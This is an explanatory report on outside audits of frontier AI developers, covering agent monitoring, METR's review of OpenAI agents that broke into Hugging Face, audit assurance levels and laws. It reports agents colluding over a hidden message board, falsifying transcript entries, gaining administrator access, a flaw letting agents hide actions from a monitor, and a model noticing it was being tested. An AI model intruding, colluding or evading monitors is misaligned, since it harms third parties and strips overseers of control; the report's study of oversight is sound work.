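Anthropic published two other sets of figures with the index. About 30,000 agents, or copies of a model working on tasks with tools, were running at any time on its most-used internal platform, and a monitor checked every action before allowing it. In August the monitor blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion decisions, or over 21,000 in total. Its log cannot show how many harmful actions it let through, so a falling block rate could mean either that the agents were behaving better or that the monitor was missing more.

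Anthropic also estimated that safety work received about 6 per cent of the computing power it used for AI research during one week in July. It called the estimate conservative and pointed out that safety research can take a lot of people's time without needing much computing power. Even without any manipulation by the company, a single week could easily be unrepresentative if one large training run started or ended.

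### The records behind METR's incident review

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills when some of the agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Almost all the records of what the agents had done belonged to OpenAI. Two METR employees and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI, over three visits, investigating the agents' behaviour. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is unusually clear about where its evidence came from.

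OpenAI set the period under investigation, 26 June to 13 July. The scope excluded earlier incidents during training, the agents' later intrusion into OpenAI's own systems, and the quality of OpenAI's investigation. METR asked for data and OpenAI supplied it, adding more on several occasions.

The first main source was a copy of the cache, in a shared software store, where the agents had exchanged messages. The copy, which OpenAI said it had made on 20 July, contained about 20 million files and directories. METR worked directly with the 1.2 million entries that began with "zz", the agents' usual way of marking a message, and identified more than 70,000 messages and files. An OpenAI researcher helped METR examine the other entries, which did not look like deliberate communication.

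The second source was a set of transcripts recording each agent's actions and reasoning. OpenAI first selected about 285 by searching for signs of the intrusion. This search would tend to find agents that took part in the attack, so METR could not use the sample to estimate what share of agents had joined. After METR noted that the data were incomplete, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts from a simple text search for agents that had used the message board. The two sets overlapped and together contained about 1,300 transcripts. The second set gave METR a much better basis for estimating how many of the board's users had joined the attack, but it still excluded agents that had never found the board.

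METR checked its data for gaps by choosing 100 messages at random from OpenAI's copy of the board and looking for the agent that wrote each one. It concluded that the agents in its data produced well over 95 per cent of the activity on the board. Many transcripts were missing small parts, so METR estimated that its transcripts covered a little over 90 per cent of the activity. A sample of 100 leaves an uncertainty of a few percentage points, but it would almost certainly have revealed a large gap. The check could not detect messages missing from OpenAI's copy.

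OpenAI could redact any non-public information from the published review. METR's private report to the company quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning, but OpenAI allowed only 30 in the public version, so METR paraphrased some of the others. OpenAI also removed some details about transcript length and about how it had trained and used one of the models. METR stated that OpenAI had removed nothing important to the review's conclusions beyond the redactions METR pointed out.

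The agents had tried to falsify the records, a risk that an auditor of soldiers rarely faces on this scale. More than 7 per cent of the transcripts contained false entries in which an agent had disguised the command it ran. The entries METR found were small experiments and easy to spot. METR found no transcript that an agent had successfully altered afterwards, but could not rule this out, and a perfect alteration would leave no trace in the transcript.

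The message board had a similar weakness. By 19 July, a day before OpenAI made its copy, agents had gained administrator access to the computers that ran the software store. METR thought the agents were unlikely to have changed the messages significantly, because it had seen no successful deletions and they had little reason to make any. But it could not check, because it had no transcripts from those later days.

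METR also could not read all the material it had received, because many transcripts were millions of words or word fragments long. It analysed them using agents running OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the attack. The agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis. METR's staff checked what they could and found that one agent had missed a large amount of data for a chart, while another had invented differences between two sets of transcripts. Sol also tended to describe events from the point of view of the agents it was studying. METR did not catch Sol lying, but was not confident that it would have noticed if Sol had lied.

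These limits affect some findings more than others. The large number of messages on the board is hard to dispute, since METR had the messages and could trace a sample to their authors. METR's descriptions of why particular agents joined the attack are less certain, because they often depend on excerpts and summaries that Sol selected. METR did not see OpenAI's report before publication and did not try to confirm its claims.

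### What developers can do that outsiders cannot

Developers can reasonably argue that outsiders would often do these tests worse. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) gives the example of gpt-oss, a model the company released for anyone to download and modify. OpenAI wanted to know how dangerous the model could become if someone retrained it for biological or cyber attacks, so it did the retraining itself. This required equipment and expertise that few organisations outside the large AI companies have.

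OpenAI was trying to produce the most dangerous version of the model it could, which is the opposite of weak elicitation. Outside experts reviewed the methods and results over several weeks but did not repeat the work. In response, OpenAI changed part of the process and published which recommendations it accepted and why it rejected the others. Such a review can reveal a poor method, but it is less likely to reveal an error in how OpenAI ran the experiment.

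Developers can also share their access with outside testers. For GPT-5, OpenAI gave some outside testers early versions of the model, including versions with fewer safeguards, and let several organisations read its reasoning. An outsider who tests only the public version may see the model refuse a request and learn little about what it could do without its safeguards. Broader access gives testers a better chance of finding the limits of the model's abilities, although they may still have less time and experience with it than its developer.

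Internal logs are valuable for the same reason. Outsiders could not have reconstructed the conversations among OpenAI's agents from Hugging Face's records alone, or included unreleased models in an estimate of Anthropic's pace. This is a stronger reason to keep developers involved in the measurement than to let them alone decide which records to search or publish.

### Disclosures against their own interest

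Developers have also published findings that could harm them. DeepMind replaced its own low score for AI research ability with one almost five times higher. Anthropic reported in 2025 that Claude Opus 4 might have dangerous biological capabilities, which required the company to apply stronger safeguards. These results are more credible than reassuring ones because each company had an obvious reason to prefer a finding of lower capability.

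In November 2026, OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* disclosed its models' log-perplexity, a previously internal measure of how well they predict text. Lower values mean better predictions, and they had fallen from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to about 0.91 for GPT-4 and below 0.8 for recent models. The post acknowledges that the disclosure gives competitors a clearer picture of OpenAI's position. This disadvantage was real but limited, since the figures also advertise OpenAI's progress, and outsiders cannot easily check them against the company's internal data.

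Anthropic's decision to admit METR is a stronger example. In the month it planned to sell shares to the public, Anthropic let METR publish the finding that its August report had understated the acceleration. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes Sam McCandlish, one of the company's founders, as saying that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that revealing exactly what was driving the acceleration would help others go faster. This is a serious safety argument, but the redactions also protect the company's trade secrets, as he acknowledged, and outsiders cannot tell which reason justified a particular redaction.

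The best-known disclosures concern the hacking incidents of 2026. OpenAI reported that its models had broken into Hugging Face, and Anthropic then searched its records and found that its models had broken into three outside companies months earlier. Freedman and Hadfield (2026), in *AI labs shouldn’t be allowed to grade their own homework*, give both companies credit but stress that the public knows about these failures only because the companies chose to report them. That claim is somewhat too strong for OpenAI, because Hugging Face's security team had noticed suspicious activity and might eventually have traced it.

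Anthropic disclosed three intrusions by its models. According to Freedman and Hadfield, a contractor had accidentally connected a test environment to the internet, and nobody detected the intrusions at the time, even though the models stole data from one company and planted malware in another case. Anthropic could probably have kept this quiet, so the disclosure makes its other reports somewhat more believable, but readers still can't tell how many other intrusions there were. Anthropic had held the evidence for months and looked for it only after OpenAI's announcement, so other developers may have similar incidents in logs that nobody has searched.

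## Outside audits of AI developers

An outside auditor with access to Anthropic's logs might have found its models' three intrusions before the company looked for them, but tests of the released models would not have revealed them. Outsiders' findings therefore depend a good deal on which kinds of checks the developer allows.

### Kinds of outside check

The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) describes how outsiders work for the large developers in this industry group. The report excludes audits of whole companies, so the table adds the inspection of internal records.

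| What the outsider does | A mistake this can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Repeats the developer's test | A fault in the marking | A test of the wrong skill |
| Reviews the test's design | A weapons test that measures only general biology | Errors made while running the test |
| Reviews the argument for safety | A conclusion that goes beyond the results | Practice that differs from the documents |
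| Runs tests of its own | A danger the developer had not considered | Abilities it lacks the time or skill to draw out |
| Attacks the safeguards | A way round the model's refusals | Attacks that nobody on the team thinks of |
| Inspects internal records | An incident the developer did not report | Records the developer withholds |

Repeating a full set of tests takes a lot of time and computing power, so outsiders usually repeat only tests whose results are surprising or close to a danger threshold. Suppose a developer sets the threshold at 50 per cent of tasks solved, and its model can really solve 46 per cent. A repeat with 100 new tasks would put the model at or above the threshold about one time in four, even if neither tester made a mistake. The outsider would need many more tasks to tell reliably whether the model is below the threshold.

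Reviewing a test's design takes fewer resources and works best before the test is run, while the developer can still change the questions. A reviewer might notice, for example, that hacking exercises built like puzzles are weak evidence of whether a model could attack a real company.

The Forum also includes outsiders who add to the developer's expertise. For GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI had biology experts try their own scenarios on a model that doesn't refuse requests and score how much it would help an expert or a novice. Such outsiders can greatly improve a developer's assessment, but they are answering the developer's question, so their work is closer to consulting than to auditing.

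According to the Forum, developers decide when to bring in outsiders and how deeply they examine the work, and give them only the minimum information they need. This protects secrets, but it also lets developers choose which of their claims outsiders check.

OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026), which advises outside testers, distinguishes three claims a test can support: that a model has an ability, that its safeguards withstand attack, or that one model is better than another. A comparison needs a fixed harness or set of harnesses, while a test of ability needs the strongest harness a capable user would plausibly have. When the UK's AI Security Institute raised a model's budget in a simulated hacking exercise from 10 million to 100 million tokens (words or word fragments), performance improved by up to 59 per cent and was still rising. Any score from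 that exercise is therefore a lower limit on what the model can do.

OpenAI also wants testers to look for cheating, refusals, faulty tasks and deliberate underperformance. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, indicated to GPT-5.5 that high scores might block its release, giving it a reason to do badly. The model still answered correctly, but in 52 per cent of the samples its reasoning showed at least moderate signs that it had noticed its alignment was being tested, which may be why it behaved well.

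Much of this advice would raise the scores outsiders obtain, so it is more credible for tests of dangerous abilities than for comparisons like the one OpenAI disputed with ARC Prize. The advice is about models, so an outsider could follow all of it and still learn little about how the company uses them.

### What an audit would add

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, reserve the word "audit" for reviews by an outsider with deep and secure access to non-public information. The outsider verifies a developer's claims about safety and security, and evaluates its systems and practices against relevant standards. Most outside testing does not meet this definition because the testers see only what any customer can see.

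Several of the paper's authors work for METR, Apollo Research or Transluce, which might get more work if developers adopted the proposal. These authors also know from experience what developers let outsiders see, which makes their description of current practice more useful.

Brundage and colleagues propose audits that cover deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by AI systems, theft or sabotage of models and data, and harm to users such as emotional dependence. They want auditors to examine the whole company, because a correct finding about one system can give a wrong impression of the developer. An auditor may test the public chatbot while employees use a more capable model with fewer restrictions, or the company may change the chatbot's filters a week later. Safeguards that work in a single conversation may fail when an agent takes many steps, and someone who steals the model can run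 it without the company's safeguards.

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) applies a similar argument to the Hugging Face attack. Tests of a finished model could not have caught it, because the problem arose much earlier in development. This is a good reason to look beyond the released product, though Apollo also hoped to become an embedded evaluator, an outsider who works inside the company with employee-like access.

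Auditors would examine computing hardware and management as well as models. For instance, a company that cannot explain what some of its computers were doing may have trained a model without telling the auditor.

### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels, which tell readers how much the auditor checked and how much the auditor took on trust.

| Level | Length | What the auditor can see | What the auditor still has to assume | Rough cost |
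|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limited (AAL-1) | Weeks to a few months | Several versions of a model, a few internal documents, some key staff | Most of what the company states is true | $300,000–$600,000 |
| Moderate (AAL-2) | Months | Part of the model's inner workings, samples of logs, records of computing use and past incidents, staff from several departments | The samples are representative and the company is not actively deceiving the auditor | $1 million or more |
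| High (AAL-3) | Several years | All models, training data and relevant internal communications, with continuous monitoring | The monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Several million dollars a year |
| Very high (AAL-4) | Continuous | All of this, plus tamper-evident logs, hardware tests and unannounced inspections | Nobody has found a completely new way to evade the checks | Several million dollars a year |

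At limited assurance, an auditor might report that three weeks of testing produced no evidence that a model could reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. At moderate assurance, the auditor would also repeat a sample of the company's tests, confirm that customers receive the model that passed those tests, and check whether staff follow the company's written rules. These checks could reveal that a developer had published only its best results or ignored its own release checklist.

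An audit at the high assurance level would probably reveal a large training run that the company had tried to hide. Very high assurance is for cases where the company or its government may be determined to cheat, such as under an agreement on AI safety between the United States and China. At that level, several independently chosen teams would check the company, and whistleblowers could earn rewards for reporting hidden computers.

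Brundage and colleagues recommend limited assurance as a minimum for all developers near the frontier, and moderate assurance as a near-term goal for the most advanced. They call the levels preliminary sketches and the costs very uncertain. They based the levels on practice in other industries and their own judgement, not on measurements of how often auditors are wrong. Two teams could test the levels by auditing the same developer with the same access and seeing whether they agree.

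At the end of 2025, limited assurance was the best anyone had achieved. Most evaluators had the same access as ordinary users, and those who saw a model early usually had a few weeks at most. One of the first limited-assurance audits was METR's review of Anthropic's report on whether its models might sabotage the company's work. METR read the unredacted report, so it could tell the public whether the redactions were reasonable. Brundage and colleagues expected moderate assurance to become possible by mid-2026 and thought the two higher levels might follow in 2027, given enough investment.

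### Who chooses the auditor

Developers have chosen their own outside evaluators. Experts have expressed concern about this, according to *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, an October 2026 Reuters report carried by NDTV. A developer could pick a lenient evaluator, or a strict one that knows little about the developer's weak points.

The auditors chosen so far do not look lenient. For its first embedded assessments, OpenAI selected Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Transluce examines how developers test their models, and Goodfire studies models' inner workings. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), criticises the terms but considers all four good picks. However, OpenAI does not have to invite them back if it dislikes their findings.

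In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic also tested each other's models. Competitors have the expertise and a motive to find faults, but they may be lenient when each is about to report on the other's models.

Brundage and colleagues propose standard contracts, so that a developer cannot look for an auditor who offers easier terms, and accreditation that auditors could lose. They also want a body to inspect the auditors, as the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board inspects those who audit American public companies. Developers would still choose their own auditors, but fewer lenient ones would be available.

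### Who pays

OpenAI offers all its outside assessors money or free use of its models, though some decline. Payment never depends on the result. Brundage and colleagues consider this rule essential but insufficient, because an auditor may still hope for more work from the same client, as auditors hired by polluters in Gujarat presumably did.

Rules for financial auditors often treat a client as a threat to independence if it provides more than 10 or 15 per cent of a firm's fees. AI evaluators would find it hard to stay under such a limit because there are so few leading developers. An evaluator paid equally by five of them would get 20 per cent of its fees from each. An auditor depends even more on a client that also buys other services from it. Before the energy company Enron collapsed, it paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for consulting.

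An evaluator that refuses payment from an AI developer still needs the developer to give it access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators should own no shares in the company they evaluate and not depend on it financially or operationally. But METR's team at Anthropic uses the company's computers and offices, so it depends on Anthropic to do this work. If Anthropic withdrew this access, METR would lose most of what makes its reports valuable.

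Insurers, regulators or customers could pay for audits instead, or the industry could fund them through a levy. A 0.01 per cent levy on a developer's annual revenue of $20 billion would raise $2 million, enough for about two audits at the lowest estimate for moderate assurance. Brundage and colleagues do not recommend a particular scheme because there is little evidence about which works best. They describe insurers as promising because an insurer loses money if it underestimates a risk.

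### Access and the choice of evidence

In a pilot review from 21 July to 11 August 2026, METR and Redwood Research each had one researcher examine the system that monitors OpenAI's agents. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the researchers could read internal code and documents and talk to some technical staff. With this access, they found a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from the monitor, and a possible way for OpenAI's Codex agents to bypass security restrictions.

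People testing only the public product would probably have missed the monitoring flaw, which is strong evidence that access matters. OpenAI told the two organisations that it had since fixed all the flaws affecting its production safeguards. They did not verify this, though they could have by trying the same tricks again.

In October, Anthropic gave six METR employees roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessment teams have. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. METR therefore cannot directly check how often customers misuse Claude. The exception for legal privilege could also matter if Anthropic's lawyers lead the investigation of a serious incident. The arrangement seems closest to moderate assurance and goes further in some respects.

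OpenAI's agreement with Apollo Research is narrower. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), a team of six will spend four months inside the company. They will investigate whether training encourages models to undermine human control, whether models do so in tests or in use within OpenAI, and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind such behavior.

Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos para detectar si sus modelos de IA intentan* (2026) describes the limits on Apollo's access. Apollo may examine only the models, periods and questions it has agreed with OpenAI. OpenAI chooses which employees Apollo can talk to, and may withhold information for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty. OpenAI has promised not to withhold data merely because they are unfavourable, but Apollo cannot easily check this without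 seeing the withheld data.

The other assessors at OpenAI have different tasks. METR can choose how to look for dangerous behaviour that the company's tests missed, and will assess whether OpenAI's own systems can recognise such behaviour. The scope of this assessment was still under discussion in November. Transluce will check whether OpenAI's safety tests after training are adequate, and plans to study in 2027 how the company uses the results in release decisions. Goodfire will mainly help OpenAI's researchers understand what happens during training, so it is more of a specialist adviser than an auditor.

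An auditor can partly overcome the developer's control of the evidence by drawing samples, as METR did when it checked OpenAI's transcripts against the agents' message board. Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to draw adverse conclusions when a company refuses access without a good reason. Financial auditors do something similar when they qualify their opinion of a company's accounts. Without such a rule, a developer with something to hide may benefit from refusing access.

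### Who controls publication

The terms for publishing results have varied more than those for choosing evaluators.

| Arrangement | Developer's control | What the outsider can say about it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's contract excerpts (2025) | OpenAI must approve publications | The contract terms are confidential |
| METR and Redwood at OpenAI (July–August 2026) | A broad public summary only, which OpenAI could redact | They could not independently disclose redactions |
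| SecureBio at Anthropic (October 2026) | Anthropic must approve publication | – |
| METR at Anthropic (October 2026) | Anthropic can require narrow redactions but has no veto | METR can dispute redactions publicly |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI (November 2026) | OpenAI can ask for redactions of confidential information | Apollo can explain how redactions affect its conclusions |

OpenAI received the full 61-page report of the summer pilot, while the public got only the summary. The later agreements with METR and Apollo are better because they at least let readers learn that evidence is missing and why it matters. Reuters had reported in October that Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what evaluators could publish, but a person familiar with the talks said Anthropic had become more open.

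SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, has the weakest rights of Anthropic's evaluators. It is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in the company's August risk report. Some secrecy on this subject is easy to justify, but requiring approval for publication also restricts findings that would not help terrorists. Anthropic plans an intermediate level of access that would let evaluators publish without approval, and will consider expanding SecureBio's rights after the review.

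Apollo's agreement has an unusual rule that it cannot publish information from an employee interview unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Suppose an engineer says that the monitoring system was off for a week. If OpenAI declines to confirm this and Apollo can find no record of it, Apollo can report only that OpenAI declined to confirm something and how that limits its conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI from mistaken or malicious claims by employees, but it restricts Apollo most where written records are poor.

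### Objections

The most obvious objection to audits is their cost. A company with billions in revenue can afford a $1 million audit, but a start-up with $5 million in revenue would spend a fifth of it. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that small companies might abandon products rather than pay. The researchers would require more thorough audits only of the most advanced developers, but it is difficult to decide which developers qualify. A threshold based on general ability could miss a specialised model that is good at little except biology.

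Developers also worry about their secrets, which an evaluator's employee could later take to a competitor. In the summer pilot, OpenAI staff accompanied the researchers, who used OpenAI devices that never left the premises. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* also provides for cooling-off periods and the disclosure of conflicts of interest. Other industries manage similar risks, for example by letting a company's possible buyer inspect confidential files under strict rules. Because such precautions are available, secrecy is a much better reason to control how auditors work than to keep them out.

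The shortage of experts may be harder to solve. Brundage and colleagues estimated in January that only a few hundred people worldwide worked full-time on outside safety assessments of advanced AI. They put METR's staff at about 21 to 50 and Apollo's at 15 to 20. On those figures, the team at Anthropic would take up 12 to 29 per cent of METR's staff, and the team at OpenAI 30 to 40 per cent of Apollo's. Both organisations may have grown since then, but they could not provide such teams to every developer. Academics and large professional firms could add people, but rapid growth would also make it easier for bad auditors to find work.

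Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR is too close to Anthropic, too small, and entirely dependent on Anthropic's permission. METR had disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges thinks an accountant with comparable ties might have to withdraw from an audit.

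METR later criticized Anthropic's August risk report, which is good evidence that these ties did not prevent METR from publishing an unwelcome finding. The objection about permission still stands. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, compared embedded evaluators with the supervisors whom regulators place in banks, but a bank cannot remove those supervisors.

Governments could do the audits themselves. Tests by the British and American AI institutes have already found faults that developers fixed before releasing their models. Brundage and colleagues nevertheless prefer private auditors under public supervision, because they do not want any one institution to have too much power over AI and because governments struggle to hire enough specialists. Private auditors face commercial pressure, so this arrangement works only if the public supervisor has the authority to punish bad work.

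Audits can also create false confidence. An auditor may accurately report that a few weeks of testing revealed no serious problem, and the public may take this to mean that the model is safe. Financial auditors have long had this problem because many people believe an audit guarantees there was no fraud. Brundage and colleagues want each report to state its level of assurance and what could make it out of date, such as a change to the model's safeguards. This would help careful readers, but a company would probably advertise only that it had passed.

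### The promises of September 2026

On 12 September 2026, Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". They would verify that the company followed its safety practices, report incidents, and help assess both its finished products and how it trained its models. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged to do the same.

By December, Anthropic had largely done what it promised with METR, though with the exclusions described above and much less access for its other evaluators. OpenAI signed agreements with its four assessors on 16 November. Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements but argues that they fall short of employee-level access. He seems right, because OpenAI's employees are not generally limited to topics agreed in advance with management. OpenAI describes the work as a first phase, so it could still fulfil the pledge later.

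Both companies also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September, along with Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI. The signatories promised to work with independent external auditors or evaluators, and OpenAI describes its agreements as part of keeping that promise. The accord is voluntary, so a company that stopped working with them would face no penalty under it, but would risk its reputation and perhaps the administration's goodwill.

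ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California sued OpenAI in November over what the state's attorney general called a loss of control, citing 80 incidents. In a lawsuit, a court can order a company to hand over records that an invited evaluator would never see, but lawsuits usually come after the damage is done.

### Legal duties

The European Union has the strongest inspection powers already in force. Under Article 92 of its AI Act, the European Commission can evaluate a general-purpose model when the developer's documents do not show whether it complies with the law, or when the Commission is investigating risks serious enough to affect the whole Union. The Commission can appoint independent experts and demand access to the model, including its source code. Since 2 August 2026, it has been able to enforce these rules with fines of up to 3 per cent of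 a company's worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The developer does not choose the evaluator in this case and cannot end the evaluation by withdrawing consent. But the Act permits the Commission to evaluate models without requiring it to, and sets no timetable. A developer could go years without an evaluation if its documents satisfied the Commission and nobody raised an alarm.

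The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI goes further by requiring independent outside evaluations, but signing is voluntary, and at the beginning of 2026 Meta and the Chinese developers had not signed it. Signatories also have an excuse for skipping the evaluations if they cannot find a qualified assessor, which is plausible given the shortage of experts.

In the United States, Illinois's SB 315 requires annual audits only from 2028, so no developer had to undergo one under that law as of December 2026. California's approach includes a registry of auditors, which can help developers and customers find an auditor but does not itself require any company to hire one.

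Mandatory audits also need standards to check developers against. Brundage and colleagues point out that existing laws mostly require developers to have safety policies but set few rules for how strict those policies must be. If a company promises only to "consider" outside advice before a release, an auditor may have to report that it kept its promise even if it acted on none of the warnings it received.
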